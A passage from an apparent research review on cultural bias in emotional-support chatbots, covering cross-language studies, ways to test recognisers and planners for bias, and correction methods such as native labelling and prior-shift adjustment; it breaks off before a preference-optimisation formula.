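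| In another language | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |
| In English, as a native speaker of that language | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |

The models were less likely to recommend confrontation when working in a language other than English. Asking them to imagine being a native speaker produced only about a third of that shift. One questioner's boyfriend answered every complaint by saying he hadn't meant to. In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him the criticism was meant to help the relationship. When asked in English to imagine being a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility. Across the whole set, the native-speaker answers used more friendly and sociable words but gave less practical help with planning a difficult conversation.

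The average shift away from confrontation covers German, Dutch and Swedish as well as Korean and Japanese, so it can't be a measure of East Asian reserve. The questions also carry the assumptions of an English-speaking forum, however well the researchers translated them. Won and Hu say that their results describe models, not language communities. They did not ask speakers of the 12 languages which advice they would prefer, so here too the different behaviour may be better, worse or neither.

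Comforting people is closer to what EmoDynamiX does. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied emotional validation, which means telling people that their feelings make sense. After each user message, the systems had to decide whether the next reply should validate. The dialogues were in English and Japanese and included ESConv, which the team machine-translated into Japanese. People labelled about 6% of the responses as validating or not, and a classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest.

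Prompted models recommended validation far too often. With three examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, caught 68% of the moments that called for validation in English and almost 100% in Japanese. But in Japanese it recommended validation nearly every time, and only 39% of those recommendations were right, compared with 37% for random guessing. The gap between the languages was much smaller on 200 messages that native speakers had judged, where the model caught 84% of such moments in English and 92% in Japanese. The evidence that models over-validate is therefore stronger than the evidence for a difference between English and Japanese.

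Pang and colleagues also come nearest to a test of an inherited component. Their own system combines a multilingual text encoder with emotion models for particular languages. The English one learned from GoEmotions, the Reddit comments labelled by Indian raters, and the Japanese one from a corpus labelled with writers' emotions. The researchers tried each alone and then both together:

| Version | Validation moments found | Recommendations that were right | Macro F1 |
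|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder only | 82.4% | 39.6% | 47.3 |
| With the English emotion model | 48.2% | 45.1% | 57.3 |
| With the Japanese emotion model | 62.9% | 44.0% | 56.9 |
| With both | 73.9% | 46.8% | 59.8 |

Replacing the English emotion model with the Japanese one raised the share of moments found by almost 15 percentage points. The choice of emotion model can therefore change what a system says, even when the text encoder stays the same. The EmoDynamiX ablations couldn't show this because Wan and colleagues never substituted an emotion model from another culture.

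The table does not prove English bias. The two versions have nearly equal overall scores, so the English model made the system offer validation less often without making it less accurate. The two emotion models also differ in design and in the kind of labels they learned from, as well as in language. If the English model were introducing foreign norms, it should cause more errors on Japanese messages than on English ones, but the published results combine the two.

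Pang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B write validating replies and used a language model to grade them. Without examples in the prompt, Llama scored 5.34 in English and 3.93 in Japanese for acknowledging feelings, and GPT-4.1 nano scored 5.95 and 5.49. The researchers attribute such gaps to English-dominated training data and to features of Japanese such as indirectness, but they tested neither explanation. The grading model may also be worse at recognising indirect acknowledgements in Japanese, which would make some of the low marks grading errors.

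The same difficulty affects the largest comparison of support over time. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested how 18 language models supported a distressed user over about 40 turns, in English and in Chinese. GPT-4o played the user, who received bad news during some conversations. In one scenario, the user regretted past choices and had to sit through a family gathering with more successful relatives. Another model rated the mood of each user message, and the average gave a score from 0 to 100.

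Seventeen of the 18 models kept the simulated user in a better mood in English than in Chinese. ChatGPT-4o scored 48.9 in English and 43.8 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 42.9 and 31.1. Most models from Chinese developers also scored higher in English, including Qwen3-235B (47.2 and 40.4) and DeepSeek-R1 (47.6 and 45.3). The exception was a role-playing model from ByteDance, which scored 37.5 in Chinese, about average for the group, and 34.9 in English, the second-lowest score in that language. All 18 models also lifted the user out of a low mood more reliably in English. Drawing the user's attention away from the problem was generally the most effective approach in both languages.

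Tan and colleagues checked the mood ratings against human labels and found them about 90% accurate in English and 75% accurate in Chinese. Part of the gap between the English and Chinese results may therefore come from the scoring, if the scorer tended to mistake restrained Chinese messages for unhappy ones. Random errors wouldn't explain the gap, because they would have raised the averages towards 50, and all of them were below 50. Another possible cause is that GPT-4o expresses relief more openly when it plays an English speaker.

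The results suggest that support is worse in Chinese, which the negotiation and advice studies can't show. But the scores came from one model judging the mood another model had acted out, not from Chinese users reporting how they felt. General weakness in Chinese would also produce the same scores, so the study gives no particular reason to blame cultural norms.

### A Chinese chatbot trained on translated English support

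In *Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2022), Sabour, Zhang and colleagues tested Emohaa, a Chinese-language chatbot with two parts, on users in China. One part offers scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which users question unhelpful thoughts and write about their experiences. For the other, an open chat, the team translated ESConv into Chinese and trained a Chinese dialogue model on it to choose a support strategy and write a matching reply. If ESConv's supporters had culturally specific ideas about when to ask, comfort or advise, the translated conversations would have kept those ideas.

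The trial had three groups. One used only the exercises, one used the exercises and the open chat, and a control group used neither. Of the 247 people who completed the first questionnaires, 134 also answered after the trial. Average depression scores changed as follows (higher is worse):

| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises only | 38 | 12.97 | 10.13 |
| Exercises and open chat | 31 | 12.61 | 9.23 |
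| Control | 65 | 11.17 | 12.49 |

Both Emohaa groups improved significantly compared with the control group on depression, anxiety and negative mood. The exact scores need some caution, because the paper's text gives an average starting depression score of 8.01, which doesn't match them.

The benefit of the open chat is much less certain. At the end of the trial, the group that had it did not differ significantly from the exercises-only group on any measure. Three weeks later, the chat group was still sleeping better, while the other group's insomnia had returned to its original level. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat adds to the benefit of the exercises. However, only 16 of the 38 people without the chat answered the follow-up, compared with 27 of the 31 who had it, so those who replied may not have been typical of their groups. The chat group also had an extra daily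 task, and the additional time and attention might have helped regardless of what the chatbot said.

No group used the chat alone, so most of the measured improvement could be due to the exercises, which were not based on ESConv. The researchers thought comparing the two parts directly would be unfair because dialogue models of the time often lost track of the conversation.

Even a clear benefit from the chat wouldn't show that its strategies suited Chinese users. Someone with nobody to talk to may benefit from almost any patient listener, including one that gives advice at the wrong moment. To test that, the team would need to have compared this chat with one trained on Chinese supporters' choices. They also didn't report which strategies the model used or how people responded to each.

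Of the 31 people who tried the chatbot, 24 thought it was a suitable chatting partner and 18 said it made them feel heard, but 14 wanted its replies to be less rigid. The rigidity might come from strategies that didn't fit the conversation, but it might equally come from translated training data or from a model that could take in only 128 words of the conversation at a time.

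## How to test whether a system is culturally biased

A support chatbot that gives Korean users more advice than American ones may be misreading their feelings, applying a rule that doesn't suit them, or giving them what they want. To find out which, a developer needs several tests that each change only one thing. Nobody appears to have run all four of the tests below on the same system.

| Test | Held fixed | Varied | What a difference would mean |
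|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on native labels | The recogniser or parser, the label set and the kind of conversation | The speakers' culture | The component makes more errors for one group |
| Matched conversations | The system and the user's problem | Cultural cues | The cues affect the strategy, suitably or not |
| Component swap | The conversations and the planner | The recogniser | The recogniser accounts for part of the gap in strategies |
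| Judgements of suitability | The conversations and the questions to raters | The replies and the raters' culture | The system's choices suit one group less |

### Accuracy and confidence by group

To test the recogniser, a developer needs messages from each group, labelled by members of that group. *BRIGHTER* (2025) is a convenient source because it covers 28 languages and uses the same seven categories as EmoDynamiX. Its annotators were fluent speakers but may not all have belonged to the culture, and a small part of the Marathi data was machine-translated from Hindi and then corrected. CEDAR and CuLEmo also have native labels, but for written scenarios. For the parser, the best available comparison is probably the one suggested earlier between *Friends* and Chinese television dramas.

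Overall accuracy is a poor test of cultural bias when most messages are neutral. A more useful measure is how often, for each group, the recogniser labels a message as neutral when native annotators labelled it as sad or fearful.

The recogniser's confidence also matters, because EmoDynamiX's planner uses the probabilities themselves. A recogniser is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its top emotion a probability of 0.7. The usual measure is the expected calibration error:

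ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Expected calibration error measures the gap between a recogniser's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, a developer groups the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and averages the gaps across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If a recogniser labels 100 Japanese messages neutral with 90% confidence, and native annotators agree with only 60 of those labels, the error is 30 percentage points. The developer should also report whether confidence was too high or too low, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap.

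A model's confidence can be more misleading in some languages than in others. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each option on a list. On matched questions in 13 other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. If an application accepted only answers above the confidence level that gave 95% accuracy in English, 90% of the answers it accepted in Tamil would be correct, which is twice the error rate. Adjusting the temperature for each language, using 500 labelled examples, reduced calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. EmoDynamiX uses the same temperature for all users.

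Calibration error also assumes that each message has one right label, as *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) points out. Suppose that for every message in a set, three of five native annotators choose sadness and two choose neutral. A recogniser that gives sadness 0.6 and neutral 0.4 matches their votes exactly. But if only the majority label counts as correct, the recogniser is right every time with 60% confidence, so its calibration error is 40 points. For ambiguous messages, comparing the recogniser's probabilities with the annotators' votes is a better test.

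A lower score for one group may also result from the change of dataset rather than from cultural bias. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion classifiers on 10 social media datasets in five European languages. Encoders trained on the test dataset scored within about a point of the best models without task-specific training, but encoders trained on a different dataset scored 8 to 15 points below those models. As with parsers, a test on Korean posts therefore needs comparable English posts as a baseline.

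Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the system treats groups equally. Piccolo and colleagues found an average gap of only one point, but their test sets were too small to rule out a gap of 4 or 5 points. Anyone reporting a bias test should state the largest gap it could have missed.

### Why translated labels can hide the error

Translating an English test set and keeping its labels is cheaper than finding native annotators, but the resulting test can score a cultural error as a correct answer. Suppose an American annotator labels "It's fine, he's the manager" as neutral, while most Japanese annotators would recognise humiliation in the Japanese version. If the developer translates the message and keeps the label, a recogniser that outputs "neutral" is marked correct. The test then measures how well the recogniser applies the American reading to Japanese text.

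Translation can also remove the messages most likely to cause problems. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scored politeness from 0 to 1 using models trained on native speakers' ratings. Scores for text by Japanese speakers had a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.09 for English text translated into Japanese. For Chinese, the figures were 0.20 and 0.13. Very polite and very rude sentences, fairly common in native text, were rare in the translations.

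The usual checks on translation quality can miss this. In that study, two popular automatic measures agreed closely with each other, but neither reliably tracked whether the translations kept the style. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) reports a similar failure for expressions with a strong cultural meaning. Human checks can also miss changes in tone. Native speakers gave Dai and colleagues' translations for CEDAR 9.16 out of 10 for factual consistency and 9.36 for fluency, but neither score covers tone. CEDAR partly avoids the problem because native speakers then labelled the translated text.

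Machine-translated questions are also easier for models than human-translated ones. Du and colleagues gave their 25 models the same questions in a human translation and in a language model's translation, and accuracy was higher with the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language. For Tamil reading comprehension, the gap with English was 15.3 points with the human translation but 6.2 with the language model's, so a developer who used machine translation would have missed more than half of the gap.

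Translated tests are sometimes reliable. Belay and colleagues cite studies in which emotion categories seem to survive translation from English into languages such as Finnish, German and Hindi. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on translated American exam questions and on tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings agreed well where the tests covered a shared school curriculum (a rank correlation of 0.89) and much less for facts about Sweden (0.51). The Swedish facts test was the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain part of the difference. Still, emotional support depends on local norms, so it is more like the facts about Sweden than school mathematics.

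### Matched conversations

To test the choice of strategy, a developer can write several versions of one conversation that differ only in their cultural cues. These invented versions use the woman whose manager gave her project to a colleague:

| Version | What the user adds |
|---|---|
| No cue | Nothing |
| Irrelevant detail | "I live on the third floor." |
| Stated cue | "I live in Japan." |
| Implied cue | She calls him "Tanaka-buchō", using his title, and worries about embarrassing the team |
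| Conflicting cues | "I live in Japan. I told him to his face that he was wrong." |

The irrelevant detail shows how much the strategy changes when the user adds any sentence. If a stated cue changes it more than that, the system could be adapting usefully or stereotyping. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a model answering as someone from India expected heated discussions because of "cultural and family expectations". The version with conflicting cues helps distinguish useful adaptation from stereotyping, since a system that still treats this user as reserved is giving the country name more weight than her behaviour.

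If none of the cues changes the strategy, the preference bias score described earlier can show whether the system overuses a strategy with everyone.

A questionnaire about values can't replace this test. Tenzer and colleagues note that a model could give survey answers that favor respect for hierarchy and still write a blunt email to a superior.

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) provides a small set of 48 matched conversations, which combine six situations, such as giving critical feedback, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee. Each conversation has a fixed opening and five replies that say much the same thing in different styles, for example from proud to humble. Three people from each of eight countries chose the most suitable reply. The accepted range for a country is the mean of its ratings plus or minus 0.674 standard deviations, rounded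 to whole replies.

The researchers named the culture in the prompt and had five models pick a reply, so the test measures how models respond when the culture is stated. On average, the models chose an accepted reply 64% of the time for both the United States and the Netherlands, 52% for Japan and 49% for India.

These scores favour countries whose raters disagreed. If all three raters chose reply 2, only that reply would count, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. If they chose replies 1, 3 and 5, the accepted range would cover replies 2 to 4, and a random guess would be right 60% of the time. A fair comparison between countries would have to adjust for this difference.

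In the human ratings, Americans favoured more self-disclosure than people from any other country, especially at work and with acquaintances. Indians expected more gratitude at work than within the family. A matched test should therefore vary the relationship as well as the country. Otherwise, testers may mistake a norm about bosses for one that applies to everyone.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed test for implied cues. It covers health advice for 60 invented users from six backgrounds: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each user has a set of cultural values, each scored +1 if the user holds it and −1 if the user rejects it. The average score of the values behind a norm determines whether the user follows the norm, avoids it or is neutral.

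One Afghan norm is hesitating to ask questions, which the researchers link to politeness and respect for authority. A user who holds both values follows the norm, a user who rejects both avoids it, and a user who holds only one is neutral. Two users from the same culture can therefore need opposite replies, so a model can't do well by applying a national stereotype.

Each user has 18 past conversations with an assistant. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from [country]" but kept greetings such as *Namaste* and mentions of halal food. The models then answered 52 real health questions for each user. The follow rate is how often the models accommodated norms the user follows, and the avoid rate is how often they respected the user's wish to avoid a norm.

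| What the model received | GPT-5.2: follow | GPT-5.2: avoid | Gemini 2.5 Pro: follow | Gemini 2.5 Pro: avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Past conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| Past conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| The user's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

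Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the contrast between the follow rate and the avoid rate to a Western default. That is plausible, but a system can often give an answer that counts toward the avoid rate without understanding the user. For example, an answer that never mentions relatives would satisfy someone who doesn't want the family involved. GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 47.3% without any information about the user. A better measure is how much each rate rises when the system has that information. Past conversations raised GPT-5.2's follow rate by only 3 points and its avoid rate by about 4.

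Stating the norms helped much more than implying them, though the models usually failed to accommodate even stated norms. But a list of one person's norms contains far more information than "I live in Japan", so the table can't show how models respond to a country name. Comparing stated and implied cues directly would require all the versions in the invented example above.

### Swapping one component

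Matched conversations can show that a system treats two groups differently, but not which component is responsible. The planner's log isn't enough to identify it either. *SETA* (2026), which describes a method for tracing faults in systems with several AI components, warns that the first component to fail visibly may only be passing on an earlier, subtler error.

A component swap is more direct. The developer keeps the planner, replaces the recogniser with one trained on native annotation from the target culture, and runs the same conversations again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives suggestions in 30% of turns for group A and 42% for group B. The new recogniser, trained on labels from group B, then processes both groups' messages:

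| Recogniser | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| Matched to group B | 30% | 33% | 3 points |

The gap can be written as a sum:

42 − 30 = (42 − 33) + (33 − 30) = 9 + 3

So the recogniser accounts for 9 points of the 12-point gap. The other 3 may come from the text encoder, the parser or the new recogniser's remaining errors. Group A's result serves as a control. If its rate had also fallen by 9 points, to 21%, the gap would still be 12 points, and the new recogniser would only have made suggestions rarer for everyone.

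*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022) divides differences between social groups in the same way. It considers, for example, how much smaller the gap in heart health between Black women and White men would be if both had the same education. Such studies must assume that no unmeasured factor affects both education and health, which nobody can verify. A developer has an easier job because they can run the same messages through both recognisers.

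The 9-point figure depends on both groups bringing similar problems. Otherwise, some of the original gap will reflect what they wanted to discuss. The figure also depends on the two recognisers differing only in the culture behind their training data, unlike the Japanese and English emotion models that Pang and colleagues compared. Training another recogniser of the new design on fresh American labels would help test whether culture explains the improvement. If it lowered group B's rate just as much, the improvement would have little to do with culture.

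The new recogniser must also use the same label set as the old one and give similar confidence levels, so that the planner can use its output. The test has to replay recorded conversations, so the 9-point figure applies to single turns and may be higher or lower over a whole live conversation.

Finally, the sample has to be large enough. The 95% confidence interval for the original 12-point gap would run from about −1 to 25 points with 100 independent turns from each group, and from about 8 to 16 points with 1,000. Turns from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so the real intervals would be wider.

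If no suitable recogniser exists, people can replace it. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that captioned photographs. Workers corrected the output of one component, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and other workers rated the captions. Fixing the component that ranked finished captions helped more (27%) than fixing the one that detected objects (18%), which surprised the designers. In a support system, native annotators could label the messages, and the share of votes for each emotion could replace the recogniser's probabilities.

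Their study also includes a real case where correcting an error made the output worse, as the perfect recogniser did in the earlier example of a planner that consoled sad users. The object detector had wrongly listed a computer in one photograph. When the computer was removed from the list, the next component rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead.

Because components depend on each other in this way, swapping them only one at a time is risky. Suppose a matched recogniser alone lowers group B's rate from 42% to 33%, a matched parser alone lowers it to 40%, and both together lower it to 27%. The separate effects add up to 11 points but the joint effect is 15, so the components interact and there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

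### Asking members of the culture

These tests don't show that 42% is too many suggestions, because group B may like them. To find out, the developer should ask members of both groups to compare replies from the two versions of the system without telling them which is which. If group B prefers the replies based on the matched recogniser and group A has no preference, the original recogniser was serving group B worse. The developer should also ask people who have used the system, because judging a stranger's conversation is different from getting help yourself.

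People from different groups can disagree about the same message. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), 321 American raters judged 1,198 Reddit posts from forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Members of the relevant group knew which forum a post came from, while outsiders saw only the text. Both groups found distress in 77% of the posts, but often not in the same ones, so comparing totals alone would have missed the disagreement. Agreement between the two groups' combined labels was moderate for the severity of distress (kappa 0.44) and higher for whether the writer wanted support (0.64).

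On average, though, members matched their own community's combined label only slightly more often than outsiders did (82.3% versus 80.5%). The differences were larger in 240 posts that the researchers had drawn at random, without searching for signs of distress. In that sample, fathers were much more likely than outsiders to find distress in other fathers' posts. Outsiders thought the writer was seeking support in 86.3% of veterans' posts, while veterans thought so in 62.7%, although this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

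Only the members knew where the posts came from, so the study can't separate the effect of belonging to the group from the effect of knowing the context. Everyone in the study was an English speaker in the United States, so the results aren't direct evidence about national cultures, but they do show that judgements can vary within one country and language.

Outsiders rated distress too high about as often as too low (18% and 19% of posts), whereas the open-weight models rated it too high on 23% to 42% of posts and too low on 4% to 15%. Claude Opus 4 rated it too low more often than too high (34% and 10%). Telling the open-weight models which community a post came from made overestimates rarer but underestimates more common. In posts from the women's forum, underestimates rose from 8% to 17%.

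A perfect score is also the wrong target for a model. The typical member scored a macro F1 of only 0.567 against the community's label, while GPT-5 scored up to 0.615. A model can therefore agree with the majority more often than a typical member does and still be wrong for the community's minority.

### Few raters, and language as a stand-in for culture

With few raters, a country's "norm" may reflect little more than the opinions of those who took part. If 60% of a population prefers one reply, a majority of three random members would choose it only 65% of the time, while a majority of 25 would choose it about 85% of the time. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that having three raters per country is a limitation.

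More raters won't help if they don't share a standard. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated stories for cultural fit. Agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for Hausa stories but only 0.33 for Xichangana ones. Developers should publish agreement figures for each group, since a model can't reliably match people who don't agree with each other.

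Language is a poor stand-in for culture in a test. Du and colleagues found that models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Both groups answered the same Tamil questions, so the difference must come from the models. To separate language from culture, a test needs people who share a language but not a culture, such as English speakers in Singapore and New Zealand, and bilingual people who write the same message in both languages.

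### Language models as judges

Hiring raters in many countries is expensive, so researchers often have a language model score the replies. This works reasonably well when the standard is explicit. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two models judged whether replies followed a documented norm and agreed well with human annotators (kappa 0.72 and 0.73). In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), model judges assessed whether emotional support replies soothed, reframed or endorsed, and agreed about as well with the average of two trained experts (0.63 to 0.72).

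Model judges work less well when the standard is what a community finds fitting. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, five model judges' scores correlated closely with those of Hausa raters (0.67 to 0.80), but none correlated significantly with those of AmaXhosa raters after correction. *JuICE* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges often fall back on middling scores in languages with little training data. Such a judge would give good and bad replies similar scores in the languages where a developer most needs to tell them apart.

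*Jury Duty* (2026) argues that evidence of a judge's agreement with "humans" is also incomplete unless it specifies which humans. In *CuBEs* (2026), annotators from 12 cultures answered 11 questions about how to evaluate AI behaviour. The majority in every culture gave the same answer to only one question. On four others, majorities in different cultures gave opposite answers, so a judge with a single standard could not agree with all of them.

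Using a model as the judge is a bigger problem when that model also helped to build the test. In CCBench, GPT-5.2 wrote the assistant's side of the past conversations, selected health questions, drew up the checklists and scored the answers, and it was also one of the five models tested. It had the highest combined score when models had to infer norms from the past conversations (0.115, against 0.109 for Qwen). Its answers may have been the best, but it may also infer norms more easily from text it wrote, or give higher scores to advice like its own. In a check of 50 answers, it agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while they agreed with each other 74% of the time. Given that level of disagreement, a lead of 0.006 is little evidence that GPT-5.2 did better than Qwen.

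Culturally-Aware Conversations has a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI's o3 generated its conversations and replies, and two other OpenAI models were also tested, but people validated all 240 replies and supplied the correct answers. Developers can reduce the risk further by using one model to generate the material and another to judge it, and by leaving both out of the ranking.

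## How the bias can be corrected, and what each method risks

A developer who has traced a cultural error to one component through testing can collect new training data, adjust the recogniser's output, retrain the language model or change its instructions. Changing the instructions takes an afternoon, compared with months to collect new data. Most of the evidence on whether these corrections work comes from general-purpose language models, not from systems built like EmoDynamiX.

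### Collecting and labelling data within a culture

The most direct remedy is to have members of a culture label messages written by other members. Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, did this for CultureCare, a set of 462 Reddit posts about personal distress (110 Arabic, 141 Chinese, 119 German and 92 Jewish). They grouped posts by the culture the poster identified with, not by language, and dropped posts by people who lived in Germany but weren't culturally German. An annotator from the same culture marked where the poster expressed distress, how intense it was, and any cultural signals, such as a family norm. A second member of the culture then checked the labels.

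Labelling took about 10 minutes per post and checking took another five to seven, so the set needed roughly 115 to 130 hours. Finding suitable posts was harder. The team started with 9,160 posts. Automatic filters cut these to 2,671, and people then rejected most of those. The final set is large enough to test a recogniser but small for training one. Most of the Chinese posts came from people living in English-speaking countries, who may express distress differently from people in China.

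Native data also carries a risk. CultureCare pairs most posts with the reply that got the most votes. On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators rated the supportive messages an average of 2.77 for empathy, and only 2.15 in the Chinese set. The most common strategy in all four cultures was providing suggestions. A planner trained to copy these replies would learn to give a lot of advice, whether or not recipients like it, so developers also need ratings from recipients.

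Labels can also preserve disagreement among annotators. Developers usually keep the majority label and discard the other votes. Suppose three of five Japanese annotators read "It's fine, he's the manager" as sad and two read it as neutral. A recogniser typically learns by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy:

L = −Σ_y q(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the recogniser's probability for emotion y and q(y) is the target. With the majority label, q is 1 for sadness, and the loss is lowest when the recogniser gives sadness a probability of 1. If the developer uses the vote shares, q is 0.6 for sadness and 0.4 for neutral, and the loss is lowest when the recogniser gives the same probabilities. EmoDynamiX's planner would then receive probabilities that reflect the message's ambiguity.

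This method can hide a cultural difference if developers pool the votes. If three American annotators choose neutral and two Japanese annotators choose sadness, everyone looks unsure in the pooled shares, although the annotators within each group all agree. Developers should record which group each vote came from. They also need more than a handful of votes per message, because with five annotators one vote changes a share by 0.2.

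Some support systems, though not EmoDynamiX, use the common-sense model COMET to predict how a person would feel. Bhatia and Shwartz (2023), in *GD-COMET*, tried to broaden its cultural knowledge. They first trained COMET's underlying English language model on 770,000 statements from CANDLE, a collection drawn from the web covering the food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions of 386 cultures. They then trained it on COMET's usual data.

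Ten graduate students, two each from India, South Korea, Nigeria, Iran and Indonesia, rated the output of both models from 0 to 3. The average score for cultural relevance rose from 2.32 to 2.62 for India and from 1.93 to 2.13 for South Korea. The South Korean score for avoiding stereotypes barely changed (1.86 and 1.92).

The new model, GD-COMET, also helped another system answer questions about scenes from films and television. In one South Korean scene, it recognised a bow as an apology. Overall accuracy rose from 59.6% with COMET to 63.5% with GD-COMET, compared with 88.8% for people. The gain was largest for African scenes (7.1 percentage points), but accuracy on Western scenes also rose by 3.2 points, so some of the improvement may have little to do with unfamiliar cultures.

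A more basic weakness of GD-COMET for emotional support is that its examples of how people react to events still come from COMET's original data, which Bhatia and Shwartz trace to North American crowd workers. CANDLE adds knowledge of customs, such as what people eat at a wedding, but not of how a humiliated employee feels. Bhatia and Shwartz also warn that CANDLE may contain stereotypes.

### Adjusting for how common each emotion is

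A developer can sometimes correct a recogniser without retraining it. If sadness is more common among the new users than in the training data, an ambiguous message is more likely to be sad than the recogniser estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) compares this to using a medical classifier during an outbreak, when the same evidence should make the disease seem more likely.

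The correction multiplies each probability by the emotion's frequency among the target users, divides it by the frequency in the training data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_target(y | x) ∝ p_train(y | x) × f_target(y) / f_train(y)

Suppose a recogniser gives "It's fine, he's the manager" a 70% probability of being neutral. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Emotion | Recogniser's probability | Training frequency | Target frequency | Product | After rescaling |
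|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.43 |
| Sadness | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.49 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.08 |

Sadness is now the most probable emotion, which might be enough to make the planner offer comfort instead of advice.

*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) shows that the rule follows from Bayes' theorem. The probability that a writer feels y, given message x, is proportional to p(x | y) × f(y), where p(x | y) is how likely someone who feels y is to write x, and f(y) is the frequency of y. The correction replaces the old frequency with the new one but keeps p(x | y) unchanged, so it is valid only if p(x | y) is the same in both groups. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) states this assumption explicitly.

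For emotions, this means that sad people in Seoul write "It's fine" exactly as often as the sad people in the training data did. But the whole concern about cultural bias is that they may not. In the example, the recogniser's output implies that a sad person is about 2.3 times as likely as a calm one to write this message (0.2/0.1 divided by 0.7/0.8). The right answer changes if that ratio is different among the new users:

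| If sad people in the target group write such messages | Neutral | Sadness | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as in the training data | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Twice as often | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| No more often than calm people | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

In the second row, sad people hide their feelings more, so the correction doesn't go far enough. In the third row, "It's fine" is a routine courtesy that reveals little about the speaker, so the correction goes too far and makes a message look sad when it is probably neutral.

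The correction also can't recover a feeling that the recogniser has missed almost completely. With the same frequencies, a message's estimated probability of sadness rises from 2% to only about 8%. And because the multiplier is the same for everyone in the target group, it also raises the estimate for people who really are fine.

Developers can get the target frequencies by having native annotators label a sample, or estimate them from the recogniser's output on unlabelled messages, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) does. The second method needs no annotators, but it could worsen the bias. If the recogniser mistakes restraint for calm, the estimated frequency of sadness will probably be too low, and the correction will push doubtful messages further towards neutral. The paper also notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. This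 applies to EmoDynamiX, because its temperature was set to help predict strategies rather than to make the emotion probabilities accurate.

The method seems better suited to a domain gap within one culture. Sadness is rare in DailyDialog and surely more common in support chats. If Americans express sadness in much the same way in both settings, the correction should help American users. Applying it to Korean users requires evidence that their sad messages resemble those in the training data. A developer who has the native labels to check this could use them to retrain the recogniser instead.

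### Retraining the model

An early attempt to build culture into a dialogue model used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey scores, which rate countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. In *Bridging Cultural Nuances in Dialogue Agents through Cultural Value Surveys*, Cao, Chen and Hershcovich (2024) created the cuDialog dataset from the English subtitles of films and television series from 13 countries. Their system took five lines of dialogue, estimated the six scores for the country the film or series came from, and attached them to the encoder's vectors to predict the next three lines.

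The main measure of success was how closely the predicted lines matched the script, using BLEU, which scores word overlap from 0 to 100. With the model mT5, BLEU rose slightly in four of the five genres, for example from 2.27 to 2.68 in comedy. With another model, mBART, it rose from 2.60 to 8.90 in comedy but hardly changed in action films. In romance, probably the genre closest to emotional support, the added scores lowered BLEU for both models.

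These results provide little evidence of whether anyone would prefer the replies. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a good reply scores badly if the screenwriter chose a different one. Their approach also assigns the same six numbers to every character in every German film, although national averages are a poor guide to individuals.

Later research trained models on people's judgements of whole answers. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) had native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rate how culturally appropriate language models' answers were, from 1 to 10. The dataset has 3,490 questions about these and other cultures, such as whether a gift of 40 yuan in a red envelope is bad luck (it may be, because "four" sounds like "death" in Chinese). *CARE* then trained models to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one.

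Their main method was direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss:

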